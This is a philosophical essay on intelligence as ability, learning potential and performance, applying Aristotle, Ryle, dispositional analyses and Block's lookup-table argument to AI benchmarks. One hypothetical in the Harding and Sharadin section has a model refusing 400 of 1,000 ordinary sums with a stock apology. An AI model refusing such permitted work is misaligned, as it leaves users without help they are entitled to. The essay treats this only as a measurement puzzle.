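# Intelligence as capacity and as demonstrated performance, and what AI benchmarks measure

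## Ability, learning potential, performance and score

Most definitions of intelligence by psychologists and computer scientists describe it as an ability or capacity, which a person, an animal or a machine has even when not using it. Nobody can observe an ability directly, so people have to infer it from performance, which is what someone or something does on a particular occasion. Schools, armies and clinics have drawn such inferences from test results for more than a century. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments and customers who deal with them, now draw them from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. This raises the philosophical question of what it is to have an ability and the practical question of how far to trust a test.

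Suppose two students, Marta and Tom, sit the same algebra exam and both score 54 out of 100. Marta slept well and has had a year of good lessons. Tom has a fever, and nobody has ever taught him algebra; he learned what he knows from an old textbook in the weeks before the exam. Few people who knew this would think the students alike, even though their scores are identical.

The 54 is a *score*, the number a test assigns to a performance. The *performance* is what each student did in the exam room under that morning's conditions, and the two performances may differ considerably even though the scores match. Marta might have solved every routine equation and left the word problems blank, while Tom solved the word problems by trial and error and lost marks through arithmetic slips. Someone who sees only the two scores can't tell which problems each student solved or how.

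An *ability* is something a person can do now, without further learning. Suppose that Tom, once he is well, could get 70 on a similar paper without opening the textbook again. Then he could already do more algebra than he showed. The fever lowered his performance but did not make him forget anything, and people would ordinarily say that he had a bad day.

*Learning potential* is a capacity to acquire abilities, judged by how quickly, and with what probability, the learner acquires them. With the year of lessons that Marta had, Tom might have reached 90. The fever put his performance below his ability, whereas the lack of teaching left his ability below what he could have learned. *Capacity* covers both what someone can do and what they could learn to do, whether or not they ever do it.

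The 70 and the 90 are assumed values. A real examiner could find them only through more performances, such as a second exam after the fever, or exams before and after a term of lessons. A score can also be higher than the student's ability, as when the student guesses well or has seen the paper beforehand.

In *Intelligence and Efficiency Tests Distinguished* (1919), the psychologist Ide had already separated tests of capacity from tests of accomplishment, observing that two students of very different innate ability may get the same score on an addition test "merely because one has had more or better training than the other". Ide's example of a capacity test was memory span, in which the subject repeats a series of digits that the examiner reads out slowly. Ide thought practice hardly changes that score, though fatigue and illness may. The word "innate" adds a claim about heredity that the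 case of Marta and Tom does not depend on. Tom's learning potential would differ from his present ability whether it came from his genes, from a house full of books or from both.

### What psychologists define and what they test

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) list psychologists' best-known definitions of intelligence before proposing their own. The first ten describe intelligence as a faculty, a capacity, an ability, a skill, or something else that a person has, and none equates it with a performance.

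Alfred Binet, a French psychologist, devised the first modern intelligence test. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), he set out "to measure the intellectual capacity of a child" in order to find the children who needed special provision at school. He thought the core of intelligence was judgement, which he also called good sense and "the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances". Walter Dearborn, an American educational psychologist, defined intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". David Wechsler, whose tests psychologists still use widely in revised form, described it as an "ability to act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment".

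The closest thing to a collective definition of intelligence is in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement printed in the *Wall Street Journal* during the public quarrel over *The Bell Curve*, a book on IQ by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray. The signatories called intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, the ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn quickly, and said that intelligence tests "measure it well". Gottfredson drafted the statement and, by her later account, invited 131 researchers to sign it. Of the 100 who answered in time, 52 signed and 48 declined. Seven of those who declined did so because they thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, and four disputed its conception of intelligence. Much of the statement concerns group differences in IQ, so a refusal to sign is weak evidence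 that someone rejected the definition. The definition can fairly be called widely, though not unanimously, accepted among specialists.

Dearborn's definition is about learning potential, while Wechsler's reads more naturally as being about what a person can do now. The field has used these words loosely. Wechsler wrote "capacity" in the 1940s version of his definition quoted in *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024), where the later version has "ability". In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer recounts that Wechsler held in 1935 that psychologists had come to treat the two words as synonyms for practical purposes. Turkheimer objects that the capacity of a car's boot is the amount it could hold, however many suitcases are in it. He largely agrees that an IQ score reflects what a person can do at present, but he complains that people who call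 it a measure of capacity are then tempted to take it for a measure of potential.

Binet was clearer on this point than many who came after him. He wanted to study the child's "condition at the time and that only", and declined to predict whether a backward child would improve. In the terms of the exam case, he wanted to measure ability, not learning potential. He had tried something close to a learning test, in which he gave people five minutes to memorise as much as they could of a passage of prose or verse. He dropped it with regret because the subject's attention may wander in that time and the examiner cannot tell.

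Binet kept a series of short tasks, each lasting no more than about two minutes, in a session of at most twenty minutes. In one of the easiest, the examiner shows the child half a bar of chocolate, then a small cube of white wood of similar size, and watches whether the child carries only the chocolate to his mouth. The examiner wants to know whether the child can tell food from other things by sight, but sees only whether his hand moves. Binet knew that much besides this ability could affect the child's response. He prescribed a quiet room, a familiar adult who keeps silent, a friendly greeting and, if the child would not answer, perhaps a piece of candy or another appointment, since such an examination depends on "the good will of the subject". He also warned examiners against talking too much, because a careless hint could help a child to an answer he would not have found alone.

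Schooling, like illness and shyness, makes it difficult to infer capacity from a score. Binet meant to measure intelligence apart from instruction. He gave the child nothing to read or write, and believed that he had "succeeded in completely disregarding the acquired information of the subject". Later psychologists doubted that anyone could. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a symposium of 1921, Colvin equated intelligence with "the capacity to learn", yet the tests in use measured it largely by what people had already learned, such as vocabulary, general information and arithmetic. Colvin argued that even a task that calls for ingenuity draws on elements that the person must have had a chance to learn. Inferring capacity from such a score therefore assumes, as he stated outright, that everyone who takes the test has had a common opportunity to learn what is in it. Tom and Marta have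 not had that common opportunity. Legg and Hutter make the same point about most standard tests today, which present one-off problems and do not directly measure learning. A person with a great capacity to learn and little education may do badly on them.

Psychologists use the term *construct* for something unobserved that a researcher infers from patterns in what people do, such as anxiety or self-esteem. Gignac and Szodorai treat intelligence as a construct in both people and machines, and define it as a person's or system's "maximal capacity" to achieve a novel goal. They include "maximal" because people who do very well on formal tests may not bother to think hard on an ordinary day. For tests of intelligence in both people and AI systems, they add three conditions. The task must be new to the examinee, everyone must take it under the same instructions and procedures, and the scoring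 must follow objective criteria that are widely agreed on.

### The parts of an AI evaluation

Most of the AI systems that now attract attention are built around a language *model*, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model on text and other data. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each word or fragment of a word that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves chance, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

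To test a model, an evaluator needs a *task set*. One task might be to count the days between 3 March and 19 April, with the correct answer, 47, stored alongside. The evaluator puts the question into a *prompt*, which is all the text the model receives and may also include instructions, a required answer format and a few solved examples. Evaluators often also use a *scaffold*, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. If the scaffold can run code, the model may write a short program to count the days. The scaffold then runs the program and adds the result to the text from which the model continues.

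A *scoring rule* then turns the answer into a mark. For the question about dates, the rule might accept only "47" and mark "47 days" wrong, or it might take the first number in the answer. For a programming task, the evaluator usually runs the model's code against a set of checks. For an essay, a human or another model grades it against written criteria.

The last step is the *reported percentage*. If a benchmark has 200 tasks and the model gets 120 right, the evaluator reports 60 per cent. This figure depends partly on how many attempts the evaluator allows. Suppose the model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a certain task on each attempt. If the evaluator allows five independent attempts and accepts any one success, the chance that all five fail is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent, so the same model's chance of getting the mark rises to 83 per cent. Where a benchmark covers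 several subjects, the evaluator must also decide how much weight each subject gets in the total.

Of these parts, only the trained weights belong to the model. The task set, the scoring rule and the method of calculating the percentage belong to the test, as do the limits on answer length and, in most evaluations, the prompt. The scaffold can belong to either the model or the test. A company may sell a model and a scaffold together as a programming assistant, and a buyer will reasonably want to test the package. The ability being tested then belongs to the *system*, meaning the model with its scaffold, and the same model in a different scaffold is a different system.

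*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes machine learning benchmarks as a combination of datasets and metrics, where the metrics are meant to capture a model's performance on tasks. This is the usual definition, but it leaves out prompts and scaffolds. Two laboratories can use the same datasets and metrics with different prompts and scaffolds, so their percentages may not be comparable. The paper also compares benchmarks to IQ tests. In both cases, someone chooses standard tasks, scores success numerically, and sometimes weights the tasks to produce an overall ranking.

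Modern test-makers set the average IQ at 100, so an IQ score gives a person's standing relative to other people. A benchmark percentage normally gives the share of tasks done, which depends on how hard the tasks are. For example, 60 per cent on school arithmetic is a very different performance from 60 per cent on research mathematics.

The four words from the exam also apply to machines. A model's performance is what it produces for a given prompt on a given run, and its score is the resulting percentage. Its ability is what it can do with its current weights. Its learning potential is what it could come to do with further learning, which usually means further training and therefore new weights. But a model can also pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed, which makes it harder to distinguish using an ability from acquiring one than it was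 in Tom's case.

If intelligence is not the performance itself, it might be an ability that a person or machine has now, or it might be the potential to learn. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow had roughly the second in mind when he called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". Intelligence might also depend on how the performance comes about. Edwin Boring's much-quoted definition, that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, however, seems to leave no gap between intelligence and performance.

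The other question is what we can conclude from a performance. Psychologists use the term *validity* for the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The same score may support one conclusion and not another. Tom's 54 is good evidence that he can do some algebra, weak evidence of how much he can do when he is well, and hardly any evidence, taken alone, of how much he could learn. Someone might use an AI system's 60 per cent to draw a conclusion about these 200 tasks, other tasks of the same kind, the same tasks with a better prompt or more attempts, or reasoning in general. Each of these conclusions needs more support than the percentage alone can give.

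## What it takes to have an ability

People who know algebra still know it when they have a fever or are asleep. Philosophers have long asked what it means to have an ability without using it. In *De Anima*, his treatise on the soul, Aristotle uses the example of grammar to distinguish three cases. Every human being is potentially a knower of grammar, because humans are the kind of creature that can learn it. Someone who has already learned grammar is a potential knower in a stronger sense, because they can use their knowledge whenever they like unless something external prevents them. Only someone who is currently using that knowledge, such as by recognising a letter as an A, knows in the full sense. *De Anima* II.1 compares having knowledge without using it to being asleep, and using it to being awake.

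These two grades of potentiality roughly match learning potential and ability. The match is loose at the lower grade because Tom and Marta both have it just by being human, whereas a psychologist would want to know how quickly each of them would learn. The upper grade comes with the condition that nothing gets in the way, and much of the modern argument about abilities is about what that condition covers.

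Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, applied the idea to the word "intelligent" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejected the belief that an action is intelligent because the person first consults the right rule in his head and then follows it. Choosing a rule and applying it to the case at hand are themselves things people do well or badly, so if every intelligent act needed an earlier act of intelligent thinking, that act would need another, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle thought that when a clown trips skilfully, the audience admires the tripping itself as an exercise of skill, not a second performance inside the clown's head. The skill is a *disposition*, a property that shows itself only under certain conditions, and not an event that a camera could record separately. In the standard example, a glass can be brittle for a century without breaking, because to call it brittle is to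 say that it would shatter if someone struck it.

For Ryle, intelligence can show itself in indefinitely many ways, whereas brittleness shows itself in more or less one. If a soldier hits the bull's-eye, onlookers who wonder whether it was luck will watch his next few shots, see what he does when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and listen to the advice he gives the man beside him. No single observation settles the matter, but a modest number of varied ones usually does. Similarly, two boys may give the same answer to a multiplication problem, one by rote and the other by working it out, and the difference lies in what else each could do. On this account, the variety of tasks in a test matters as well as their number, because two hundred near-identical sums, like two hundred shots at one range in still air, reveal little about what else a person could do.

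Ryle also distinguished intelligent capacities from habits. Each performance of a habit copies the last, while someone acting intelligently adjusts to what happened before and so keeps learning. Some readiness to learn is therefore part of the ability itself, which makes the line between ability and learning potential less sharp than Aristotle's example of the grammarian suggests.

### The simple conditional analysis and its counterexamples

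Ryle explained brittleness by what would happen if someone struck the glass. Many philosophers have explained abilities in the same way, with trying in the place of striking. The result is the *simple conditional analysis*:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried.

Philosophers have long used the conditional account of ability in arguments about free will, and G. E. Moore defended a version of it in 1912. Some argue that even if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything anyone does, a person could still have acted otherwise, in the sense that she would have done so if she had chosen to. In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Barbara Vetter calls the free will debate the classic setting for the question of what an ability is.

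The analysis gets many cases right. A pianist reading the newspaper would play the piece if she tried, and someone who has never touched a piano would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) points out that anyone who rejects the analysis still has to explain why it comes so close to being correct.

But Tom did try, working at the exam all morning and getting 54. It is therefore false that he would have got 70 if he had tried, so on this analysis he was unable to. The same problem arises when a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, since few people would conclude that she can't make such putts. The problem comes from the word "would". Philosophers usually judge a sentence of this kind by imagining a situation as much like the real one as possible, except that the person tries, and in that situation Tom still has his fever.

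Work on dispositions had turned up similar cases. In 1994, C. B. Martin described what he called *finks*, which give a thing a disposition or remove it at the moment of the test. His example was an electrical wire, which is live if current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. A dead wire might be attached to a device that detects any touch and instantly makes the wire live. Current would then flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead until touched. With the device reversed, a live wire goes dead on contact, so no current would flow. The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, current would flow" and the disposition it is meant to define can therefore each hold without the other. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), saw nothing mysterious in this, because anything can cause anything, and so the stimulus itself might remove the disposition.

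*Masks*, which Mark Johnston described in 1992, stop a disposition from showing without removing it. A crystal glass packed with styrofoam is as fragile as ever, though it would not break if someone struck it. Alexander Bird's antidotes work the same way, since a poison stays poisonous when the person who swallows it also takes the antidote. Bird (2004) concludes that the simple conditional analysis of dispositions is false. Most of the field agrees, but *Teleological Dispositions* reports that Sungho Choi denies that finks and masks are counterexamples. The paper replies that his view makes it hard to see why so many people have taken them to be counterexamples.

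Tom's fever looks like a mask. He needed rest, not lessons, to get his algebra back, which suggests that he had the ability throughout. Someone who can dance until she tries to, and then flails from nerves, is closer to a fink case, because trying is what makes her fail. It may often be impossible to tell whether nerves briefly removed a person's ability or only blocked it.

The obvious remedy is to add Aristotle's proviso to the analysis, so that S would do A if S tried *and nothing interfered*, but this requires an account of what counts as interference. A kazoo will not buzz with paper stuffed into it, wax on the reed or a finger over the end, and anyone can lengthen that list. Its items have only one thing in common, which is that they stop the kazoo from buzzing. If "nothing interferes" just means that nothing stops S from doing A, then everything has every ability, since even a stone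 would sing if nothing stopped it. *Agents’ Abilities* (Jaster, 2020) adds a further difficulty. Two darts players may each hit the bull's-eye seven times in ten but fail under entirely different conditions. They have the same ability, yet an analysis that listed the interfering conditions would need a different list for each player.

Lewis proposed a more careful reform. Roughly, a thing has a disposition if it has some inner property that would join with the stimulus to cause the response, if the thing kept the property for long enough after the stimulus. That deals with finks, because a glass that turns to steel has not kept the property. It does not obviously deal with masks, because the packed glass keeps its structure and still doesn't break.

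Tom, the golfer and the packed glass all have the ability or disposition in question, although the conditional is false. The conditional can also be true when the ability or disposition is missing, as with the dead wire that goes live when touched. Keith Lehrer gave an example of this in 1968. A man has a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with his hand, so he would take one if he chose to. But he can't bring himself to choose it, so he is "utterly unable to touch one". Jaster thinks that what the man can choose is too open to argument, and prefers the example of a patient in a coma. If the patient intended to raise her arm, she would no longer be in a coma, and the arm would go up. The simple analysis therefore implies that she can raise it now, which is plainly wrong.

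S must surely also be *able* to try, but adding this condition makes the analysis of ability circular. Applying the analysis again, so that S can try if she would try if she tried to try, does not help.

### Three repairs

Alfred Mele observed that he was able to golf, but not just then, because he was in his office and it was too small. He had the *general* ability to golf but lacked the *specific* one, which requires being in a position to act here and now. A defender of the conditional analysis can use this distinction to say that the analysis was only ever about specific abilities. On this view, the golfer lacked the specific ability to sink that putt but kept her general ability to sink putts like it, and Tom lacked the specific ability to score 70 that morning. But when teachers or employers ask what someone can do, they usually mean the general ability, so the defence leaves out the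 abilities that matter most to them. It also doesn't resolve the example of the man with the sweets.

Jaster replaces the single imagined situation with many. Someone has an ability, on her "success view", if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. The quantity that counts is what she calls the modal success rate:

modal success rate = (relevant situations in which S intends to do A and does it) ÷ (relevant situations in which S intends to do A)

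Suppose there were a hundred equally important ways Tom's morning might have gone. In ninety he is well, and in eighty-five of those he scores 70 or more. In the other ten he has a fever and never scores that high. His success rate is 85 per cent, which is comfortably enough for a general ability, even though on the actual morning he has a fever and fails. If we count only the mornings with a fever, the rate drops to zero, so he lacks the specific ability. The same formula covers both kinds of ability, and anything between them, depending on how many facts about the real situation we hold fixed.

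The same device helps with the case of a famous juggler in a coma. If the coma stays fixed, there are no relevant situations in which she intends to juggle, so there are none in which she succeeds, and Jaster requires some successes for an ability. If only her training stays fixed, she succeeds in many. The account therefore explains why people say both that she can juggle and that she can't.

The success view also allows for degrees of ability, which a yes-or-no conditional can't do easily. Suppose one weather forecaster has a method that works for 99 per cent of weather patterns, and another has a method that works for 55 per cent. On a day when both would be right, they have equal ability under the simple analysis. Under the success view, the first has more ability because that forecaster's method is reliable across more weather patterns. Jaster adds a second dimension, the quality of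 the achievement, since a virtuoso and a beginner may both reliably finish the sonata.

We can observe only a person's *track record*, the proportion of actual attempts that succeeded, which is evidence for the modal success rate but not the rate itself. An exam score is a very short track record. To apply the account, someone must also decide which situations are relevant, how much weight each one has and what proportion of successes is enough. Jaster lets these decisions vary with the context in which people are speaking. Some philosophers find it odd that a person's abilities should depend on the interests of whoever is talking about her. It may be better to say that the person stays the same while different speakers ask different questions about her. If so, anyone who reports an ability should say which question they asked.

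Vetter instead holds that people and objects have *potentialities*, which are more basic than any facts about other possible situations. We specify a potentiality by what it is a potential for, without mentioning a trigger. A glass simply has the potential to break, so there is no "if struck" condition for a fink or a mask to interfere with. Potentialities come in degrees. A rock can also break, but we call the glass fragile because it has that potential to a much higher degree. Abilities fit this pattern well, since people also have them to a greater or lesser extent.

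Vetter still has to explain what makes something an ability rather than a mere possibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she takes potentialities to obey the ordinary logic of possibility, but Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that abilities do not. A hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in his life has shown that it was possible, but not that he has the ability to hit it. Similarly, someone with a face-down pack of cards can pick a card that is red or black on request, but has neither the ability to pick a red one on request nor the ability to pick a black one. Whatever card he draws will be one or the other, so if ability were just possibility, he would have at least one of those abilities. Grading potentialities by degree might explain why the darts player lacks the ability, since his potential is very slight. Explaining the card example seems to require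 something more, such as control over the outcome.

### What stands in for trying in a language model

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the conditional analysis to language models. They identify the model with its weights and architecture and treat everything else, including the prompt, the method of picking words and the scaffold, as background conditions. According to them, most people who build and test models use something like this definition: a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least some background conditions.

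Having an ability requires some degree of reliability. A program that picked every word at random would produce a correct proof once in a very long while, but nobody would say that it could do mathematics. Even reliable success, though, can be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen all of these vases before and memorised their labels, or he may be sorting them by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. In either case, his perfect record is little evidence that he can detect forgeries.

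They therefore add a condition about trying. A model can do A if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at A whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at doing A. They call being directed at A "trying" for convenience, but the account doesn't require a model to have intentions or a will. A model is trying to add, for example, if the hypothesis that it is adding predicts its outputs better than the hypothesis that it is doing something else.

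To check this, they propose a behavioural test. Suppose a model is asked for 23 + 34 and answers 57. The tester first changes something that matters to the sum, such as 23 to 24, and sees whether the answer changes. The tester then changes something that doesn't matter, such as rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34", and sees whether the answer stays the same. If the answer changes in the first case but not the second, it counts as an attempt at addition, even if it is wrong.

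An evaluator following Harding and Sharadin's protocol runs many questions under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and measures the success rate among the rest. Suppose a model is given 1,000 sums, refuses 400 of them with a stock apology, and gets 570 of the other 600 right. The usual score is 57 per cent. But the apology is the same whatever the numbers in the sum are, so the refusals don't count as attempts, and the success rate among real attempts is 95 per cent. Harding and Sharadin warn against giving such a figure much weight when the model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

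The distinction helps with some puzzles about commercial models. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability to produce harmful text, and the filter would act as a mask. Developers also often train models on human ratings of their answers. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful and leaves intact how well it does when it tries. If such training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, the model would be like Lehrer's man with the sweets, and they admit that their analysis might then give the wrong answer. To fix this, they borrow an idea from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, who require that some action be practically available to the agent such that, if she tried to do it, she would do A. Critics object that "practically available" is itself a term for ability. For a language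 model, at least, one can measure availability as the probability that the model produces a text that counts as the action, though someone still has to decide how low that probability can go before the action stops being available.

If a model gives correct sums under only one odd prompt, whether it can add depends on what the prompt contributes. If the prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57", the model will be right about 23 + 34, but it will still output 57 when 23 becomes 24, so under the analysis it correctly gets no credit for addition.

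A longer prompt could list all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers with their sums. The model could then pass the behavioural test by copying out the right line each time, since its answers would change with the numbers but not with the wording of the question. Harding and Sharadin want to exclude prompts from which a model merely repeats information, but they concede that no purely behavioural test can distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same outputs. In that case, they think researchers may have to look inside the model.

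Now suppose that the prompt contains no answers but begins with an instruction to reply as a Victorian bank clerk. The model adds thousands of unfamiliar pairs of numbers correctly with this preface and produces nonsense without it. The definition requires only one good set of background conditions, so by that definition the model can add. Yet the preface has nothing to do with arithmetic, so removing it looks like an irrelevant change, which should not affect a model that can add. The analysis gives a clear answer only if the evaluator fixes the preface first and varies the rest. Harding and Sharadin count prompts as background conditions, but their example of an irrelevant change, from "what is" to "what is the sum of", also alters the prompt. They therefore need a sharper boundary between the background conditions and the question.

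Jaster's success view gives a different result for the same model. Its success rate is close to zero across all the prompts people might reasonably use, but close to one in conversations that open with the clerk. A school choosing a homework tool should care about the first figure, while someone who fears that a model could help make a weapon should care about the second, because a determined user needs only one prompt that works. It seems fair to say that this model has an ability to add that very few conditions bring out, and to report those conditions along with the claim.

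### A summary of performances or a state behind them

On a *deflationary* view, an ability is only a pattern in what someone does and would do. "Tom can solve quadratic equations" only summarizes his actual and possible performances. A *realist* holds that the ability is an inner state of Tom that explains those performances.

Much recent work on AI tends towards a deflationary view of ability. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, and prefers the word to "intelligence" because capability can be observed. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) equates capability with a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, so one failed item is not enough for a diagnosis. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a model is capable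 of a task if its probability of success reaches a set threshold, which is meant to exclude lucky guesses. The paper also says that the threshold ensures that the model has "the intrinsic features required" to solve the task. The definition doesn't support this realist claim, because a model that has memorised the answer can meet any threshold.

Readers often take Ryle for a deflationist because he mocked the search for hidden mental machinery, though Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, argue that he was not trying to reduce skill to anything simpler. The best case for the deflationary view doesn't depend on him. People told good chess players from bad ones for centuries while knowing almost nothing about the brain. Similarly, Daniel Dennett points out in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* that a financial genius may know everything worth knowing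 about bank balances without knowing how the bank's machines store them. A child, an abacus and a pocket calculator have little in common inside, yet each can be used to get sums right. And if all we know about the inner state is that it produces correct sums, citing it explains about as much as saying that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Realists, who regard dispositions as real and irreducible properties, draw their best argument from finks and masks. Packing the glass in styrofoam completely changes what would happen if someone struck it, but the glass itself stays the same. Its fragility therefore seems to be a property of the glass, not a set of facts about what would happen to it. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) describes how realists use these cases to make this argument. Similarly, a week after the exam, without having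 opened a book, Tom solves problems he couldn't solve before. It is natural to say that something in him lasted through the fever and now accounts for his success.

A deflationist can answer that masks refute only the simple conditional, and that a fuller summary would include how the glass behaves out of its packaging and what Tom does when he is well. This answer is good but incomplete, because the summary can't include everything that might happen to Tom. If it did, it would cover what he does after a year of lessons, and ability would include the potential to learn. The natural way to limit the summary is to vary everything except what Tom has already learned, but then what belongs in it depends on his inner state again. The deflationist is better off with a language model, because one can specify exactly what stays the same, which is the weights. Even so, if capability is defined by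 the evaluator's protocol, one would have to say that a system gains a capability when a better prompt raises its score, though its weights haven't changed. It is more natural to say that earlier testers had missed something.

Realism has awkward results too. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) sets out two ways to define a model's capability. Under the first, the model has a capability if it behaves approximately like some function, such as addition, over a stated range of inputs. Under the second, it has the capability if it contains a circuit, a group of connected parts, that can compute the function, even if the circuit is never active. By the second definition, a model could have the capability to add even if no input would ever make it use the circuit. Hardly anyone who needed a model to add would call that an ability. Finding the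 circuit would be excellent evidence about how the model adds, if it does, but wouldn't show that the model would ever use it.

The most defensible view seems to be a combined one, close in spirit to Lewis's reform, in which an ability is an inner state that would produce success across a suitable range of attempts. For many practical purposes, the choice between views of ability hardly matters. If an evaluator draws 200 tasks at random from a larger collection, ordinary statistics can estimate the success rate on the whole collection, however the system works inside. The choice starts to matter when someone wants to predict performance on a different kind of task, because that depends on whether the system's method carries over. It matters most for a system whose performance is faultless, such as the machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that looks up every reply in an enormous table.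 A deflationist has to accept that this machine has the ability, but a realist can still ask how it got the answers.

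## Whether intelligent behaviour is enough for intelligence

Block's lookup machine belongs to a debate that the British mathematician Alan Turing started in 1950. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, and proposed a game in its place. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and has to decide which is which. The machine tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts Turing's prediction that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct answer after five minutes.

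According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing held that doing well in the game is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might play badly. A machine that refused on principle to lie, for instance, would lose as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine. Turing therefore did not mean the game as a definition, and the dispute is about whether success in it is enough for thinking.

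### From passing the test to replying sensibly

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) considered how someone might define intelligence using Turing's game, and improved the definition several times before arguing against it. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

The crudest definition is that a thing is intelligent if it passes every time it takes the test. Like Boring's remark that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, this makes the test infallible. Nobody could say that a machine had passed by luck or failed because a fuse blew. Block therefore replaced passing with a disposition to pass, so any single result is only evidence of intelligence, just as one exam is only evidence of how well Tom knows algebra.

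That version still makes intelligence depend on the judge. A sharp judge might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style, and a gullible one might accept a machine with no intelligence. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. To remove the judge, Block supposed that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. He doubted that anyone could but wanted to give his opponents every advantage.

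Finally, he replaced the disposition with a capacity. A paralysed person has no disposition to reply sensibly, and neither does someone who sees an advantage in seeming stupid, yet both may be intelligent. The final definition equates conversational intelligence with the capacity to reply sensibly to a series of remarks, "whatever they may be". The system must therefore be able to handle anything the judge could have typed, as well as what the judge did type. In the terms of the exam case, this capacity is an ability, because it requires no further learning.

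### The lookup-table argument

Block thought that even this was not enough. In a test that lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is finite, because people type at a limited speed on keyboards with a limited number of characters. Block imagines a vast team of programmers who write one sensible reply to every opening remark the judge could make. They then do the same for every remark the judge could make next, and so on to the end of the hour. To keep the replies consistent, they answer as Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would. The machine only has to find the conversation so far in this tree of remarks and replies, and type the reply stored there.

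A table-lookup machine would seem to remember things. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) gives the example of a judge who types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for the name. It would answer "Pradeep" because the programmers wrote a branch for conversations that begin that way, and another branch for a judge called Michio.

Block's argument has four premises:

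1. A machine of this kind is possible.
2. It would have the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the judge typed.
3. It would not be intelligent.
4. If something could have this capacity without being intelligent, the capacity is not enough for intelligence.

It follows that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. Block also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*. He does not require the processing to be like ours. He thinks that if we met Martians who wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology differed from ours. He claims only that at least one kind of processing, such as looking everything up, rules out intelligence.

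### Could there be such a machine?

With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a conversation only 100 words long, counting both sides, has 20,000¹⁰⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁴³⁰. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could store a whole string, they could together store only one in every 10³⁵⁰ of the possible strings.

This overstates the size of the table in two ways. The programmers write only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's words multiply the number of entries. If the judge types 50 of the 100 words, that leaves 20,000⁵⁰, or about 10²¹⁵. Most of those strings are also nonsense. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about five bits of information per word. That is equivalent to 32 equally likely choices for each next word instead of 20,000, so the judge's 50 words have about 10⁷⁵ possibilities,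 just under the number of atoms in the universe. But each further word multiplies the total by 32, so after only four more words from the judge, the table would need more entries than there are atoms. The judge may also type nonsense, and the machine needs a sensible answer to that too.

Shieber, a computer scientist, calculated how long the machine could keep up a conversation if it used the whole universe as its memory. He assumed one bit for each of the smallest volumes in which physics might allow a bit to be stored, and rounded the total up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the size of the table, so this memory would run out after about 670 bits, which is some 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even a universe with room for 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would be enough for only about 800 words.

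A memory that large would also be far too slow, because a signal would take billions of years to fetch a reply from the other side. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) calculates that this delay cuts the limit from 37 seconds to 27. For a ball of storage a mile in radius, holding a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit would be less than six seconds. If only the judge's words count, as in Block's tree, these times roughly double but are still short.

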